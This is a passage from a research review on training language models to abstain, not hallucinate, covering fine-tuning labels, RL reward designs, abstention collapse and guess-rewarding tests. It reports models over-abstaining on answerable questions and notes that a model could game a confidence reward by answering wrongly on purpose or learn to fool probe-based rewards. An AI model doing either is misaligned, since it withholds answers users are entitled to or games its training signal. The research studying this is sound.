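*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question that a model answers correctly in 3 of 10 samples. The table shows how the model would learn to respond under different rules.

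| Rule | Label | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 10% | Known | One of the correct answers |
| Cutoff of 50% | Unknown | An abstention |
| Cutoff of 10%, with stated confidence | Known | "I'm only about 30% confident", then a correct answer |
| One training example per sample | Mixed | A correct answer three times and an abstention seven times |

The cutoff serves as the confidence threshold in Chow's rule. Yang and colleagues set it at 10%, which makes sense only if the penalty for a wrong answer is a ninth of the reward for a right one. If the model answered 100 questions like this one with the same accuracy, it would get 30 right and 70 wrong. With a cutoff of 50%, it would learn to abstain on all of them. Yang and colleagues found that a higher cutoff made the model more reliable but also more likely to withhold right answers.

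Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model is right. If its true rate on a question is 30%, it still has about a 15% chance of getting at least five of the ten right, and a 50% cutoff would then label the question known. If its true rate is 10%, it has a 35% chance of getting all ten wrong, and even a 10% cutoff would then label the question unknown.

### Two early methods

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each question only once and labelled the question by whether the answer was right. In one version of their method, they replaced the training answers to questions the model got wrong with phrases such as "It is impossible to know". They tested LLaMA-13B on factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. After ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, the model got 66.5% of the questions right. After R-Tuning, it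 answered 44% of them and got 87% of those right. Errors therefore fell from 33.5% to 5.7% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 66.5% to 38.3%.

In the main version of R-Tuning, the target for an unknown question is the correct answer followed by "I am unsure". This also trains the model to produce facts it hasn't learned, which later research suggests can do harm. A third version uses the same kind of targets but sorts the questions without checking whether the model's answers are right. It samples ten answers to each question and treats the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain, so it misses mistakes the model makes every time.

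Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 trivia questions. With a cutoff of 10%, the new model abstained on 48% of the questions that neither it nor the original model could answer correctly, and on 10% of the questions that the original had answered correctly. Using one training example per sample raised these figures to 68% and 16%. The training barely affected other tasks, such as summarizing and creative writing, on which GPT-4's average rating of the model's responses fell from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10.

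### Why training on new facts can increase hallucination

Ordinary fine-tuning pairs every question with its correct answer, whether or not the model has learned the fact. Suppose the fine-tuning data include an obscure person's birthday that never appeared in pretraining. The person who wrote the answer had looked it up, but the model has no information linking the date to the name. Several researchers had suspected that imitating such answers teaches a model to state things it doesn't know.

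In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They sampled 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none was right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size. The model learned these facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly, by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the training set made up of unknown facts it had learned. On kinds of question that were absent from training, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each tenth, so learning where a place is located could apparently make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

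When half the training examples contained unknown facts, accuracy peaked at 43.0% and fell to 38.8% with further training. Stopping early or leaving out the unknown facts avoided most of this decline. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers in the unknown examples with "I don't know". At its best point in training, the resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for the model that always answered. Further training no longer lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered.

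### Forgetting through interference

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was probably learning to give answers that its knowledge didn't support. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a different cause. They argue that new facts disturb the stored facts that most resemble them.

They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it reliably produced and 8,000 it never produced, and tracked its accuracy on other facts it reliably produced, which they held out of training. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they trained on the known facts alone, accuracy did not fall this way.

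Kaplan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first updates only the model's attention layers, which move information between words, and freezes the feed-forward layers, which store much of the model's factual knowledge. The second, self-distillation, trains the model briefly on known facts, saves a frozen copy, and then trains the model on all the data, with a penalty whenever its output probabilities move away from the copy's.

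| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary, on known facts only | (none in the data) | 95.8% |

Freezing works because it stops the model from learning the new facts, so it suits developers who want to change only how a model responds. Self-distillation lets the model learn nearly all the new facts while forgetting few old ones. Methods that limit how much the parameters change did much worse, scoring at most 83.4% on the held-out facts. Self-distillation also worked on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

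The remedies also worked on more realistic data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak. Self-distillation limited the drop to 1.7 points, and training only the attention layers limited it to 0.9. A judge model rated the self-distilled model's responses slightly higher than the ordinarily fine-tuned model's, and the attention-only model's slightly lower.

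To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. This suggests that the model was neither simply learning to guess nor running out of storage. If it were simply learning to guess, both kinds should have done similar damage, because it had no prior knowledge of either. If it were running out of storage, a large number of either kind should have displaced old facts.

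They then made names of intermediate kinds by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of an identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of these names were to those of real cities. With 10,000 new facts of each kind, forgetting rose steadily with similarity:

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
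|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each name has a "key" that retrieves its answer. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece strengthens "Greece" for every name whose key overlaps with Bergadena's, including Milan's. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once "Greece" or another country overtakes "Italy". The disturbances from many new facts partly cancel, so their typical combined size grows with

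√(number of new facts × average squared overlap)

A hundred times as many new facts with the same overlap would therefore cause about ten times the disturbance. Facts the model holds with a wide margin survive longer. Kaplan and colleagues say this account predicts which names cause more forgetting, but not how much.

The experiments are good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but they don't rule out that models also learn to guess in other cases. Kaplan and colleagues count a hallucination only when the model gets a question wrong that it previously got right. They didn't measure whether training on unknown facts makes a model less willing to abstain when it never knew the answer. Self-distillation would not stop a model from inventing an unpublished birthday if it already did so before fine-tuning. The model would still need to be trained to abstain.

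### Questions near the boundary

A question that a model gets right in 3 of 10 samples is neither clearly known nor clearly unknown. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that such questions give the model contradictory training signals. A lucky guess can put one question in the known group, while a badly formatted answer puts a similar one in the unknown group.

Their method, GeoDe, finds these questions with a probe trained on the model's hidden states for 10,000 trivia questions. The probe draws a line between known and unknown questions. For the tenth of questions closest to this line, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than chance. An and colleagues therefore keep only the quarter of the remaining questions that lie furthest from the line, label each as known or unknown according to its side, and fine-tune the model on those.

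The score combines answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones, with a maximum of 100. On trivia, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 after R-Tuning and 77.6 after GeoDe. Training on the quarter of examples closest to the probe's boundary gave 73.2. A simpler filter, which keeps a question only if ten sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, scored 76.2, so it achieves about half of GeoDe's gain over R-Tuning without a probe.

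An and colleagues also tested models on questions with a text that contained the answer, sometimes adding a second text on a related subject as a distraction. The table shows results per 100 questions. The last column is estimated from their published scores.

| Texts and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Abstained where the original model was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful text, original model | 71 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
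| Helpful text, R-Tuning | 61 | 12 | 27 | about 13 |
| Helpful text, GeoDe | 56 | 9 | 35 | about 16 |
| With distraction, original model | 64 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| With distraction, R-Tuning | 50 | 15 | 34 | about 16 |
| With distraction, GeoDe | 53 | 13 | 34 | about 14 |

With only the helpful text, GeoDe made fewer errors than R-Tuning but withheld more right answers. With the distracting text, it did better on both counts, but 9% to 13% of its responses were still wrong. In one case, the model was asked who Anakin Skywalker was. After it read a distracting text about an actor who had played him, the probe's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.59. This was still above the threshold for abstaining, so the model answered, giving the actor's name.

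An and colleagues also varied the mix of 20,000 training examples. A larger share of known questions increased both correct answers and errors, while a larger share of unknown ones reduced both. They conclude that this kind of training cannot eliminate both over-abstention and hallucination. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their evidence shows a trade-off in these models but doesn't establish a general limit. But users can still ask doubtful questions that were left out of the training data, and the model must then either answer or abstain.

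### Whether abstention carries over to other questions

Developers cannot include every kind of question in the training data, so the value of this training depends on how far it generalizes. Zhang and colleagues described refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. When they tested R-Tuning on factual questions about new topics, LLaMA-13B answered 30% of them instead of 44%, but the accuracy of its answers still fell from 87% to 76%. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse on multiple-choice questions in new subjects. It answered only 2% of them and was right about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing among four options.

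Yang and colleagues tried several kinds of question with their version that uses one example per sample, after training it only on trivia.

| Test questions | Abstained when it had no right answer | Abstained when the original model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 68% | 16% |
| Questions people typed into a search engine | 65% | 24% |
| Who wrote a given paper from 2023 | 86% | (none were known) |
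| Easy questions the model had generated | (all were known) | 9% |
| Multiple choice | 10% | 4% |
| Multiple choice, after adding 284 such examples to training | 79% | 45% |

The training carried over to other questions with short free-form answers, although it caused more over-abstention on the search-engine questions. It mostly failed on multiple choice, where the model nearly always picked an option. Adding 284 multiple-choice examples fixed this, but the model then declined almost half of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

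Models often do better on questions that nobody could answer. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B declined at least 95% of questions such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal lives. But these test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that always abstained would have scored 100%. The result also depends on the model. In tests by An and colleagues, R-Tuning led Llama 3 8B to decline 92–98% of such questions, but Qwen3-8B only 68–83%.

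The wording of a question about mice catching cats reveals that something is wrong, while a question about an obscure person's birthday looks much like one about Einstein's. Abstaining correctly on the first kind is therefore weak evidence that a model will do so on the second. The same caution applies to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), which trained reasoning models on mathematical problems, some of which lacked a necessary premise. A single training example worked at least as well as the full set of 1,125. One example cannot teach a model which facts it lacks, so the training probably brought out an existing ability to notice that a problem is incomplete.

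Results are less encouraging for questions whose answers change over time. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on such questions. The models improved somewhat on other kinds of question, but the paper concludes that abstention is hard to generalize beyond the training domain.

Some apparent failures may come from faulty tests that mark sensible responses as wrong. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found that 17.2% of the labels looked suspicious in one part of AbstentionBench, a collection of tests of when models should abstain. Some of these labels treated abstention as the correct response to open-ended questions that a sensible model would answer with caveats. Others gave one narrow answer to vague factual questions, where abstaining would have been easier to defend.

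### Labels that go out of date

A label of "known" or "unknown" applies to one model at one time. In An and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B got 66% of the trivia training questions right and Qwen3-8B got 55%, so at least 11% of the questions need different labels for the two models. Reusing Llama's labels for Qwen would train Qwen to assert facts it hadn't learned, while reusing Qwen's labels for Llama would train Llama to abstain on questions it could answer.

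Fine-tuning can also make a model's own labels wrong. Kaplan and colleagues found that as their model learned new facts, its accuracy on partly known facts, which it had produced under some prompts but not others, fell from about 64% to 43%. This was a larger drop than for facts it had held firmly. Many questions correctly labelled "known" before training would be mislabelled afterwards. Even training only on well-known facts lowered accuracy on the most weakly held facts from about 16% to 5%. Self-distillation kept accuracy on the partly known facts at about 58%, so it might keep labels valid for longer, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't combine it with training to abstain.

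New information causes the opposite problem. If developers label a birthday as unknown to a model and the model later learns it, the old training example will teach the model to decline a question it can now answer. Access to documents has a similar effect. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore bases its labels on what the model can answer with its retrieved documents, and makes abstention the target only when the model and documents together lack the answer.

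Developers can sample the model again and relabel the questions, but this takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues generated more than 15 million answers to label their data for a single model. Reinforcement learning avoids this separate step because it scores answers the model has just produced.

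## Teaching abstention with reinforcement learning rewards

To teach abstention with reinforcement learning, developers have to decide what "I don't know" should score.

The usual reward for mathematics and coding gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with probability p of being right therefore averages p points if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even a random guess at someone's birthday averages 1/365 of a point, so abstaining never scores better than guessing.

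Most research on abstention rewards uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

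If only right answers earn points, abstentions and errors get the same negative advantage in any group that contains at least one right answer. If a group contains none, every reward is equal, so every advantage is zero. This kind of training can therefore make abstention less likely, but never more likely.

### What ordinary reasoning training does to abstention

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems, then gave them unanswerable questions. In one, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1. Without this information, many answers are possible, but a model trained in the ordinary way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered that 37 was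 erased.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unsolvable word problems before training and on 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three sets of unanswerable questions, the abstention rate after training was at most 16% and usually 1% or less.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unsolvable versions, for which only abstaining earned a point. After this training, the base model Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 73% to 94% of the unanswerable test questions, up from 1%. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less. When half the training problems were unsolvable, the same model's accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

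This reward still gives nothing for abstaining on solvable problems, so a model that can't find the solution is better off guessing. The training therefore teaches a model to abstain when a question is faulty (such as one test set's question about where all aliens are located), but not when the model lacks a fact.

The effect also appears in larger models. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. Reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have some internal representation of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, reasoning training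 may damage the tendency to abstain more than the ability to recognize unsolvable problems.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also abstained less often than the related model DeepSeek-V3 on three sets of unanswerable questions in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026). R1 abstained on 52%, 9% and 64% of the questions, and V3 on 58%, 31% and 72%.

The evidence for newer models is thinner. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 on parts of AbstentionBench. The three abstained on 62% to 68% of mathematical problems with missing information and 56% to 67% of questions with false premises. On questions whose answers might have changed since training, they abstained 73%, 36% and 20% of the time, respectively. So the weakness persisted in models from late 2025. It is unclear whether reasoning training caused it, because Pan and colleagues had no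 versions from before that training to compare.

### A reward with three values

The simplest remedy is to score errors below abstentions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, answering earns 0.3 points on average under the ordinary reward and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer. Under the three-valued reward, answering earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so it should abstain. The confidence threshold for answering is then 50%, which is what Chow's rule gives for a penalty of 1.

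The table shows the advantage that GRPO gives to an abstention in groups of twelve responses.

| Responses in the group | Only right answers earn points | Three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 7 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.58 | +0.39 |
| 10 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0 | +2.24 |
| 10 right, 2 abstentions | −2.24 | −2.24 |
| 12 abstentions | 0 | 0 |

With the three-valued reward, the model learns to abstain on the first two questions and to answer the third.

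Wei and colleagues used TruthRL to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. With documents, Llama's error rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its share of right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. When they instead rewarded only right answers, accuracy was higher, at 60.3%, but the error rate was 39.5% and the model almost never abstained. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

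The behavior carried over to some other tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the TruthRL model made fewer errors than the original model (12.7% against 16.3%) and gave slightly more correct answers. A model trained with R-Tuning, which teaches abstention through labelled examples, abstained on 91% of the same problems.

They also varied the reward for abstaining. If it is r, answering pays when p is above (1 + r)/2.

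| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the threshold from 25% to 50% cut errors by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it from 50% to 75% cut errors by another 3.6 points but right answers by 6.1 points, so the model lost 1.7 right answers for each error it avoided. Chow's rule predicts a loss of between one and three over that range, so the model's behavior roughly fit the theory.

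### When a model stops answering

A group of twelve abstentions gives no learning signal (last row of the table of advantages), even if the model could have answered the question. If this happens on every question, the reward can no longer change the model.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with TruthRL's reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. With batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything. They blame the groups that contain only errors and abstentions, which early in training outnumber the other mixed groups that contain abstentions. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in such groups, so the model learns to abstain before its answers can improve.

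Even a very small reward for abstaining can teach a model to abstain on almost every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5 7B as a search agent, a model that looks things up in several steps before it answers. Right answers earned 1 point and wrong ones 0. With no reward for abstaining, the trained agent answered 49% of questions correctly. When abstaining earned 0.05 points, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. An agent maximizing its expected reward would have abstained only when it had less than a 5% chance of being right. Agents that first learned to search by imitating a stronger model did not end up abstaining on nearly everything, even when abstaining earned 0.8 points.

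Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why training can end so far from the rational policy. Their analysis treats the decision to answer as a gate that opens with some probability g. Collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.
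- The gates for different questions share parameters, so learning to abstain on hard questions also closes the gate on easy ones.

Training usually includes a KL anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities, which developers expect to prevent this kind of drift. But the effects of the reward and the anchor on the gate g are both proportional to g(1 − g), so both vanish as g approaches zero.

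Suppose a model starts by answering 88% of questions. When it answers only 12%, g(1 − g) is about 0.1, and when it answers only 0.1%, g(1 − g) is about 0.001. The anchor's pull also grows with the distance the gate has moved. That distance more than doubles between these two points, but the pull is still almost 50 times weaker at the second. Meanwhile, the average reward has risen from a negative number to nearly zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

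GRPO can cancel the size of the penalty for errors when the model rarely answers. Suppose developers want a confidence threshold of 90% and set the penalty at 9 points. Once the model rarely answers, a typical group of eight responses has at most one answer and seven abstentions. That answer's advantage is +√7 (about 2.65) if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 9 points or 1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the penalty's size. The model therefore learns as if the penalty were 1 and the threshold 50%. A common fix for groups that provide no training signal is to discard them and sample more, but Che and colleagues prove that this changes nothing per response generated.

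They tested the account on Qwen2.5 1.5B, using a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost points overall. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering a tracked set of 500 easy questions fell from nearly 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones.

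In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, gave no answers for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. Collapse is therefore not always permanent, though few developers would keep training for that long.

The experiment used a fixed first token to signal whether the model would answer, so it doesn't show how fast models collapse when they abstain in their own words. TruthRL's success is compatible with the theory because its penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so GRPO has no larger penalty to cancel. With retrieved documents, Llama also started with more right answers than wrong ones, so answering earned a positive reward on average. On NaturalQuestions, it started with 39% right and 55% wrong, so the same reward could cause collapse there.

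### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose training the model without the option to abstain. It must answer every question and report a confidence between 0 and 1. After training, developers choose a threshold and withhold answers whose confidence is below it.

The reward has a part for correctness and a part for confidence:

reward = α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

Here Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when the reported confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right. There is no gate to close, so the signal doesn't vanish in the same way.

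The weight α has to be large enough that the model can't get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose α is zero and the model is right 30% of the time. If it reports a confidence of 0.3, its average reward is 0.79. If it deliberately answers wrongly every time and reports 0, its reward is 1. With α = 2, the average reward for answering honestly is 1.39, while the reward for deliberate failure is still 1. Whenever α is above 1, greater accuracy raises the average reward at every level of confidence.

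Damani and colleagues had already combined correctness with a Brier score on reported confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Che and colleagues consider this the closest work to their own, and their analysis gives a reason why this reward should resist collapse.

In their tests, the confidence reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, again in a single run. They read confidence from the model's hidden states with a simple probe. The method has not been tested with confidence that the model states in words, and they cite evidence that stated confidence depends more on how committed a model is to its answer than on whether the answer is correct.

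### Adjusting the reward for abstaining

Other researchers keep abstention as an option and change how training rewards it. The simplest approach is to try several fixed rewards. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, using four-option medical exam questions and giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for an error. With an abstention reward of −0.5, answering has the higher expected score whenever a model's confidence is above 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options. Neither of their models abstained at this setting. With a reward of 0.3, which raises the threshold to 65%, Qwen3 4B's error rate fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, but it also gave about a quarter fewer right answers. Granite 3.3 2B abstained on every question at the same setting.

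The right value therefore depends on the model. The tests used about 100 questions, so small differences in these results mean little. Jha and colleagues also tried harder math problems with open-ended answers, on which Granite almost never abstained before training. Reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Supervised training on examples of "I don't know" solved this but greatly reduced the number of right answers.

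KARL adjusts the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one response in a group is right, the question counts as solvable, and both errors and abstentions score −1. If none is right, abstaining scores +1. TruthRL tested a similar reward with labels fixed before training and found no benefit, probably because the model's knowledge changed during training. KARL instead labels each question during training, based on the current group of responses.

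To keep the model from collapsing into abstention, KARL begins with a stage that rewards only right answers on half the questions. Errors and abstentions on those questions earn the same reward, so a group containing only those gives no training signal and can't push the model towards abstaining. The reward on the other half keeps the model in the habit of abstaining. When Gao and colleagues used the right-answer reward for all questions in this stage, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed.

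KARL's test of solvability is easy to pass, however. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time has a 94% chance of getting it right at least once in eight attempts. KARL would nearly always treat that question as solvable and train the model to answer it, although 70% of its answers would be wrong.

TIAR instead keeps TruthRL's reward and then adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempted answers that are right. For the group with 3 right answers and 7 wrong ones, this adds 0.4 and roughly doubles the advantage of abstaining. Pan and colleagues first tried building the adjustment into the reward, but this raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which weakened the signal for the few right answers.

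TIAR's gain over TruthRL is small. For Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR balanced missed and unnecessary abstentions better on 17 of 31 parts of AbstentionBench, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for TruthRL. Each method was run only once, so these differences could be due to chance. Pan and colleagues do not report error rates.

AWA-RL, Zhang, Fan and colleagues' method for search agents, estimates before training the probability p that the model gets each question right. The reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" setting. For a question with p = 0.3, abstaining earns 0.7 when γ is 1, which is more than the 0.3 that answering earns on average. When γ is 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.21, so the agent should answer. A further adjustment guards against collapse by lowering the reward whenever the agent abstains more often than the estimates imply.

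Among agents that had first learned to search by imitation, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 produced more right answers than a fixed reward of 0.2 (52.9% versus 48.8%), with almost the same error rate (27.9% versus 27.3%).

### Explaining an abstention

Abstain-R1 rewards the model for saying why a question has no answer. For example, a problem defines x and asks for x² + y, but never defines y. Abstaining earns 0.3 points, and naming the missing value earns another 0.7. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference.

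Some supervised training followed by reinforcement learning with this reward raised a 3-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 9% to 68%. The model gave a correct explanation for 55% of the unanswerable questions. Users can learn from such an explanation what information to supply, which they can't from a bare "I don't know".

On answerable questions, though, an error scores 0 and an abstention scores −1. A model that doesn't know the answer should therefore always guess, so the method helps only with faulty questions. Liang and colleagues added this penalty because, without it, the model abstained on 36% of answerable questions instead of 20%.

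### Rewards from inside the model

Checking every claim in a long answer is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of this checking with probes that read a model's hidden states. They worked with Gemma 3 12B and questions that call for long factual answers:

1. One probe marks the factual claims in the answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
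2. When a claim looks false, the model has to maintain it, retract it or correct it.
3. Other probes, which read a frozen copy of the original model, score the retraction or correction.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring 300 training steps this way cost about $3,800, while scoring them using a large model with web search would have cost about $344,000. Running the probes on a frozen copy of the model makes it harder for the model being trained to learn to fool them.

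The reported 58% reduction in hallucinations requires running the probes during use and picking the best of 32 proposed corrections for each suspicious claim. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 of the 58 percentage points. The corrections themselves accounted for another 13. Without probes or corrections, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original.

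The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, and 59 with corrections inserted, so the improvement did not come from making far fewer claims. The main limit is detection. The probes caught 56% of the hallucinations, and the model failed to resolve 42% of the ones they caught. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside model, both labelled the training data and judged the results, so any consistent errors it makes would not show up in the score.

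### Fewer errors or fewer answers

The table gives the percentages of right answers, errors and abstentions, in that order. The middle column shows results for reinforcement learning without a reward for abstaining. This is a fairer baseline than the original model because reinforcement learning can improve accuracy even without that reward.

| Method, model and questions | Before | Without abstention reward | With abstention reward |
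|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG with documents | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |
| TruthRL, Llama 3.1 8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 |
| KARL, Llama 3.1 8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 |
| TruthRL, Qwen2.5 7B, NaturalQuestions | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
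| KARL, Qwen2.5 7B, NaturalQuestions | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |
| Fixed reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B, medical exams | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | (not tested) | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |
| AWA-RL, Qwen2.5 7B, multi-step search | 53.0 / 47.0 / 0 | 55.2 / 43.6 / 1.2 | 52.9 / 27.9 / 19.2 |
| Abstain-R1, Qwen2.5 3B, answerable questions | 48.8 / 32.4 / 18.8 | 67.5 / 32.0 / 0.5 | 57.2 / 22.4 / 20.4 |

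Compared with the original models, TruthRL with documents, KARL and Abstain-R1 all reduced errors while giving more right answers, and AWA-RL kept accuracy level. Compared with the middle column, every method lost some right answers. AWA-RL had the best ratio, avoiding nearly seven errors for each right answer lost, and TruthRL with documents avoided about five. Both had access to documents, which may make it easier to tell whether an answer has support. On NaturalQuestions, without documents, KARL with Llama avoided two errors per right answer lost, and TruthRL avoided 1.5. Abstain-R1 avoided slightly less than one.

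KARL's advantage over TruthRL depends on the model. Llama answered 13 more questions per 100 when trained with KARL than with TruthRL, and about 60% of the extra answers were right. Those answers would have raised its score even under TruthRL's scoring, so TruthRL had made Llama too cautious. Qwen answered about 33 more questions per 100 with KARL, but only 43% of the extra answers were right, so abstaining would have scored better under TruthRL's scoring.

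None of these methods brings errors close to zero while the model still answers questions. Of the answers the models give, between about 18% (Qwen3 on medical exams) and 48% (KARL with Qwen2.5) are wrong. Granite avoided errors on the medical exams only by answering nothing. All the trained models are small, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, and a larger model might be better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

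Under any finite penalty, a model can also still gain points on average by giving answers that are sometimes wrong. To aim for at most one wrong answer in a hundred, developers could set the penalty at 99 points, but then any model that is right less than 99% of the time would lose points by answering everything. That satisfies one of the conditions for collapse, and GRPO would treat the penalty as 1 point once answers became rare. Training a model to report its confidence avoids both problems, since developers can set the threshold at 99% after training, but how many questions the model still answers depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

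## How tests reward guessing, and how often current models hallucinate

Developers test their models throughout training and tend to release the versions that score well. If the tests give no credit for abstaining, teaching a model to say "I don't know" can make it look worse, even if doing so prevents many errors. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why hallucinations persist after post-training.

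### The case for always guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They assume that each question has a finite number of plausible responses and that at least one of them would earn the point. The probabilities that each response is right must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above zero. Giving that response earns more on average than abstaining.

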